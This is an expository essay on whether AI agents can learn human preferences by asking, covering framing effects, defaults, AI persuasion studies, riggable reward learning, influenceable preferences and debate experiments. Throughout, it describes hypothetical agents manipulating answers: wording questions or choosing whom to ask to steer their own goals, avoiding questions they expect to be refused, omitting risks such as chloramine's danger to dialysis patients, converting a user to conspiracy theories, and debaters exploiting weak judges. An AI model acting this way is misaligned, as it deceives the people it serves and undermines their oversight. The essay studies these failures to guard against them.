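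People may lack settled preferences about ordinary things too. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling an existing one. For example, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price to sell the second bet, even though they know the odds and prizes of both. They may have had no fixed ranking of the bets, and constructed one ranking when choosing and another when pricing.

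If Slovic is right, a question can help create the preference it was meant to discover, which is one reason a change of wording can change the answer. This is often harmless. The owner of the storage room may have no opinion about a vase until the assistant asks and she thinks about it. The effect becomes a problem when the assistant can predict which way of asking will produce which answer. Shah would have the assistant ask her how she wants to be asked, but she may have no settled preference about that either.

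### When the AI has to choose a summary

A patient can usually ask another doctor for a second opinion, but an advanced AI might propose a plan that no human expert could fully follow. The AI would then have to choose which effects to describe, and people could object only to those.

Suppose an AI that manages a town's water supply proposes replacing chlorine with chloramine, a disinfectant that lasts longer in the pipes. The town council reads the AI's summary, which covers the cost, the taste and the bacteria, and agrees. But chloramine harms patients unless clinics remove it from the water they use for dialysis. The councillors could easily understand this risk and would want the clinics warned, but they don't ask for a warning because the AI left the risk out of its summary.

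Two accurate descriptions can also lead to different decisions. In Montgomery's case, the lower courts focused on the very small chance of grave injury to the baby and found no duty to warn her. The Supreme Court gave more weight to the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, which is itself an emergency that can injure the mother.

Some effects may be hard to describe. Armstrong imagined an AI that makes an explanatory video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, using a colour scheme that happens to hypnotize that viewer. The AI could truthfully say "I'll show him an explanatory video", which sounds harmless. To give a fair summary, it would have to know that people object to being persuaded this way and explain an effect that no human had noticed.

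### Help with judging

One way researchers have proposed to help people judge such plans is to break a hard question into parts that a person can check, while AI assistants answer the parts and combine the results. One councillor could check the claims about pipes and another the claims about clinics. But whoever divides up the question has to think of including the clinics. Mistakes can also be hard to find in a long argument. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, a person who checks ten at random has only a 5% chance of finding the mistake.

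Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what its world model already contains. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the difficulty in 2021 with an AI guarding a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but training it to give answers that people rate as correct could teach it to say what people believe instead of what it knows. Even an AI that always answered truthfully would help the council only if somebody asked about dialysis, or if the AI knew that dialysis was worth mentioning.

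In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested having a second AI present another human judge with the best case against the first AI's plan. This could help with incomplete summaries, because the second AI would gain by pointing out what the first had omitted. To choose its objections well, the second AI would need to know what the judge cares about.

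*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, that tested debate on scientific and technological subjects most people know little about. In the basic version, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

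Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI instead argued for one answer, which could be true or false, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so people who had read a debate did only moderately better than chance. Because they had started below 50%, guessing the second time would also have raised their score, by nearly nine points on average.

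Groups did better, with their accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting. When the researchers tested individuals on a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain could be due to chance. Replacing the human judges with AI models gave mixed results. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could also be due to chance.

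Carro and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed too. Debate has tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without such an advantage, it hasn't consistently worked better than having judges answer directly. An advanced AI explaining an unfamiliar plan would have this kind of advantage. In another experiment, however, debaters trained with a weaker AI as judge also learned to exploit its weaknesses.

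All the questions in Carro and colleagues' study had correct answers. Debate might therefore help the council find out what chloramine does in a dialysis machine. It's less clear that debate would help the councillors decide how much they value better-tasting water. If they have no settled view, a persuasive debate might give them one instead of revealing what they already wanted.

### Refusing what one can't understand

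A defender of asking can reply that a person doesn't have to understand every plan to answer safely. The person can reasonably say "Don't do anything I can't understand", and a well-motivated agent will obey. This would turn many potential disasters into missed opportunities, without requiring the agent to know whether the person would have liked the plan.

Refusing every plan that people can't understand could give up more benefit than the harm it prevents. Suppose an AI offers 100 such plans. Ninety-five would each bring a benefit of 1, and the other five would each do harm of 10. Refusing them all avoids 50 in harm but gives up 95 in benefit. If the bad plans each did harm of 100, refusing would avoid 500 in harm and be the better choice. But someone who can't understand the plans may not know how harmful the bad ones are.

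Much of the value of an advanced AI might come from ideas that people couldn't have had themselves, such as a cure that works in a way no doctor can understand. People who refused such ideas could fall behind those who accepted them, a pressure like the one Dai described in the 2021 debate. Refusing can also be dangerous when doing nothing could lead to harm. This is why the law lets doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for consent.

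The agent also has to work out what "understand" means. Nobody understands every detail of even a simple plan, so the person presumably wants to understand the parts that matter to her. To identify those parts, the agent needs the same knowledge a doctor needs to decide which risks are material. The person also has to notice when she doesn't understand, and the Argentine patients who overrated their knowledge might have seen no reason to refuse.

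Some people would rather not hear the details. Kerr and Reed accept that a patient can decline to discuss the risks and trust her doctor. She could similarly tell an AI to do whatever it thinks best for her, but it would then need to know her values well enough to act on them without checking with her.

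## Can the wording of a question decide the answer?

People who fully understand a plan can still answer a question about it differently when the wording or presentation changes, even if the facts stay the same. This is called a framing effect. An AI that asks people what they want usually chooses the wording, so it can influence their answers.

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) told students that a disease would probably kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes to fight it. About 150 students read each wording of the question.

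| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

Both versions describe the same outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses.

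Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers to the same problem from 88,181 volunteers in 47 countries. The effect of the wording was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in a large replication before the pandemic. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the survey's data, reports that 66.2% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 36.5% when they read about deaths. The gap is smaller than in 1981, but it still implies that at least about 30 people in 100 would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

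Some psychologists doubt that these people are being irrational, because the two versions may suggest different facts. For example, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. An agent could prevent that misunderstanding by giving both numbers.

An agent can also affect the answers by how it divides up its questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which has the same odds but wins $10 more or loses $10 less. When another group saw the amounts for each pair combined, all 86 people chose the better pair. An agent that asks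 about two parts of a plan separately could therefore get two sincere answers that the person would reject if they saw them combined.

### Answers chosen in advance

A question can come with a default, an option that takes effect unless the person chooses another. "I'll delete these files unless you object" and "Shall I delete these files?" offer the same choice with different defaults. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies of defaults, which had 73,675 participants in total. According to Columbia Business School, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If half of people choose an option when it isn't the default, a shift of 0.68 would mean that about three quarters choose it when it is. The effect varied a lot, and in two of the studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

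Published studies may exaggerate such effects, since researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) examined nudges, a broad class of changes to how people encounter a choice. After correcting for unpublished results, they found no evidence that nudges work on average.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the effects of different nudges vary widely around this average of 0.04 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues' model also implies that the true effects have a spread of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, roughly one nudge in five has an effect above 0.3. An average near zero is therefore not very reassuring if an agent can try many wordings and learn which ones work.

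### How far can an AI shift someone's view?

An agent can also argue for an answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted people's views on British political issues 52% more than a fixed message from the same model. The difference was 41% for GPT-4o, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations can affect political behaviour as well as opinions.

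The effect may be much smaller in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, then for another eight. During those eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. The researchers estimate that in a vote on basic income, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

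The quiet approach failed partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with set conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is less reassuring when an agent asks permission, because its question brings up the subject.

In another of their tests, which is a closer comparison, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The first group's views ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favourable. If an agent's slanted summaries had the same effect on someone who would otherwise approve half of its plans, she would approve about 57%. But people's views about their own belongings may be harder to change than their views about social media, and the researchers had told the chatbot to be favourable.

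A survey researcher usually writes one question for everyone and has to accept the results. An agent can choose the wording, order, timing and default for each person, and it may have a reason to prefer one answer.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an agent that learns its goal by asking while pursuing it. In their model, a goal is a reward function, which gives a score to every possible course of events. The agent tries to get the highest score it can under whichever goal it ends up with.

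In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child scores 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's. How much the child can influence the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the child already knows.

| What the child knows | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
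|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with an even chance of either career | 50% banker, 50% doctor | The same goal as the mother would give | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor, perhaps differing from the mother's answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

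A learning process is riggable if the agent can push the expected result in a direction it chooses. The expected result is a weighted mixture of goals:

> Expected goal = Σ P(answer, given the agent's choices) × goal set by that answer

The process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change this mixture. It is uninfluenceable if facts the agent can't change determine the goal, so that asking only reveals them. In the second row, the child can't make banking more likely, but if the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which parent the child happens to ask.

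This weaker protection can fail badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the opposite goal. It still has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But it now always wants its opponent to win, which it can easily achieve by losing on purpose.

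Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the model allows for enough possible worlds, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected results.

An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to score worse than another by every goal it might learn, but an agent with a riggable process may. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's goal, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's goal. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its possible goals would lead the agent to choose such a plan.

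An agent may also avoid asking. In one simulation, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its goal counts as half banker and half doctor. It therefore goes for the banker's money without asking, which scores 4.9 by this mixed goal and −0.1 by the doctor goal. Similarly, an agent might avoid asking whether it can delete some files because it expects the person to say no.

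The proof that a free answer can't make an agent's expected result worse assumes that the answer reveals a goal the person already has. It doesn't apply here because the answer sets the goal, so hearing it can leave the agent worse off.

If an agent knows that a person will choose the sure programme when the question mentions lives saved, and the gamble when the question mentions deaths, it can determine her answer by choosing the wording.

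Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent that has to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it must instead pursue the goal somebody *would have* put there had the agent never been switched on. An agent that asks people what they want could similarly aim for the answer a person would have given to a standard question.

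Someone still has to choose the standard question. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while it is running. To avoid this, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking".

### When the person changes too

An AI may also cause lasting changes in what someone wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, scoring it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. The total is therefore −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. An AI that tries to maximize the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

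Once that has happened, asking Bob doesn't help, because he will sincerely say he wants more conspiracy theories, perhaps no matter how the AI words the question.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and find problems with all of them. If the AI serves the person's initial preferences, it may hold them to views they would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thinking that its user once endorsed. If the AI serves the person's final preferences instead, it has an incentive to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that training language models on people's ratings can resemble this second approach, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

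The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider lets an AI act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of the AI doing nothing. Bob's two versions disagree, so the AI can't show him anything. The researchers warn that this rule may often leave doing nothing as the only choice.

The same mathematics can also describe good influence. Suppose an AI persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves. The numbers could be identical to those for a bad influence, but many people would be glad the AI persuaded him. So the pattern of changing preferences doesn't by itself show whether an influence was fair.

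### Is there such a thing as a fair question?

Armstrong similarly argued in an online discussion that no fundamental difference separates acceptable questions from unacceptable ones, and that nobody had managed to draw even a practical boundary. His opponent couldn't see why asking should be so hard, since a good interviewer doesn't have to be a genius. Armstrong replied that the difficulty was the AI's preferences, not its ability, because an AI might know exactly how people would like it to ask and have no reason to ask that way.

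Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that people's goals are partly unsettled. If so, a fair question can't always be one that brings out a person's real goal, because the person may not have a settled one. Byrnes also thinks people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers a proposal by the researcher Max Harms to compare someone's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalize any difference. Armstrong and colleagues' envelope uses much the same baseline. Harms admits that his rule would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. If designers also applied the rule to answers, the assistant in the storage room couldn't tell the owner that a box contained letters, because this might change her answer.

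The baseline could instead be what someone would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doubts that reflection would always lead to a definite result, and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that a mind that breaks problems into smaller ones has to stop the parts working on them from manipulating each other. The commenter thought there might therefore be a natural way to avoid manipulation that any advanced AI would need to find. Byrnes doubted that human minds consist of such separate parts.

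Armstrong and Byrnes make a good case that no simple definition covers every question, but designers can still rule out some unfair questions. The two versions of the disease problem are meant to convey the same facts. If someone understands both and her answer still changes, the change doesn't come from learning anything about the disease. Cases are harder when one question gives her more facts than another, or different facts.

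### Asking more than once

An agent steers the answer on purpose if it chooses a question because of the answer it will produce. Companies do this too. Tversky and Kahneman mention that the credit-card industry wanted shops to describe a price difference as a discount for cash, because customers resist a surcharge for using a card. An agent steers the answer by accident if it has no interest in the answer but its wording happens to favour one. Training can blur the difference by rewarding wordings that get a "yes", even if nobody planned it.

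Asking the same question in several wordings and trusting only stable answers works well against accidental effects of wording. If the owner of the storage room agrees to "throw out the old papers" but not to "destroy the family letters", the assistant shouldn't rely on either answer and could keep the box for now. The extra questions take up her time, so they make most sense before a serious or irreversible action. She may also notice the repetition and give the same answer just to be consistent.

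This method is much weaker against an agent that steers on purpose, because the agent can write several slanted versions. It can also leave the same fact, such as the danger of chloramine to dialysis patients, out of all of them. And Bob's answers could be stable after the AI has converted him.

When the answers disagree, the agent could average them, but the result would depend on which wordings it included. In the global survey, giving the two wordings equal weight would put support for the sure programme at about 51%. With three versions about lives saved and one about deaths, support would be about 59%, so an agent that could add its own versions could still steer the result.

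Averaging the parents' goals prevents the child from choosing a career by choosing whom to ask, but it creates another problem by favoring the goal that is easier to satisfy. If one parent wants the child to become a banker, the other wants the child to become a doctor, and their goals get equal weight, banking scores 5 (half of 10) and medicine scores 0.5 (half of 1). The designers would have to put the two goals on a fair scale before averaging them, which requires a judgment about values.

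### Asking how to ask

Shah suggested letting people choose how the agent asks them. In the disease problem, the agent could first ask, "Would you rather hear how many people will live or how many will die?" But if the wording of that question also affects the answer, the agent has to ask how to word it, and this could go on forever.

The regress can stop if people's preferences about their own preferences are consistent. Tversky and Kahneman say people would want their preferences not to depend on wording. So someone whose choice between the programmes changes with the wording may still ask to see both versions, however the agent puts the question. Seeing both may resolve the conflict, as it did when people saw the combined bets. But Tversky and Kahneman think it isn't obvious which answer people should give up in the disease problem.

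She could also choose the format before the agent has a plan, for instance by telling it always to state both how many people would be saved and how many would die. This would make it hard for the agent to word its questions to get a particular answer. It would help against both deliberate and accidental steering, but only for the kinds of question she had thought of.

Otherwise, the agent can avoid steering the answer by choosing the wording at random, as Shah proposed. If the wording depends on a coin toss that the agent can't affect, the learning process could be uninfluenceable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition. But if someone's answer depends on the wording, the coin toss determines her answer, so an uninfluenceable process can still fail to find out what she wants.

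So the regress doesn't have to go on forever, but stopping it doesn't guarantee that the agent has found a preference that already existed. That hardly matters when the choice is between two colours of paint, but if it is between two advanced AI designs, it would be better to delay if possible and let people think.

### Hearing the other side

None of these methods reliably reveals a fact that the agent has omitted, but presenting opposing cases might. An agent with no stake in the answer can give the best reason for and against its plan itself. But an agent that steers the answer on purpose could write a weak case against its plan, so another person or a separate AI would have to argue that side, as in a debate.

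Debate seems better suited to judging facts, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, than to judging unsettled preferences. The two sides also usually start from a plan that somebody else has chosen. If an agent offers only two ways to clear out the storage room, the debaters may never mention that the owner could leave the room as it is.
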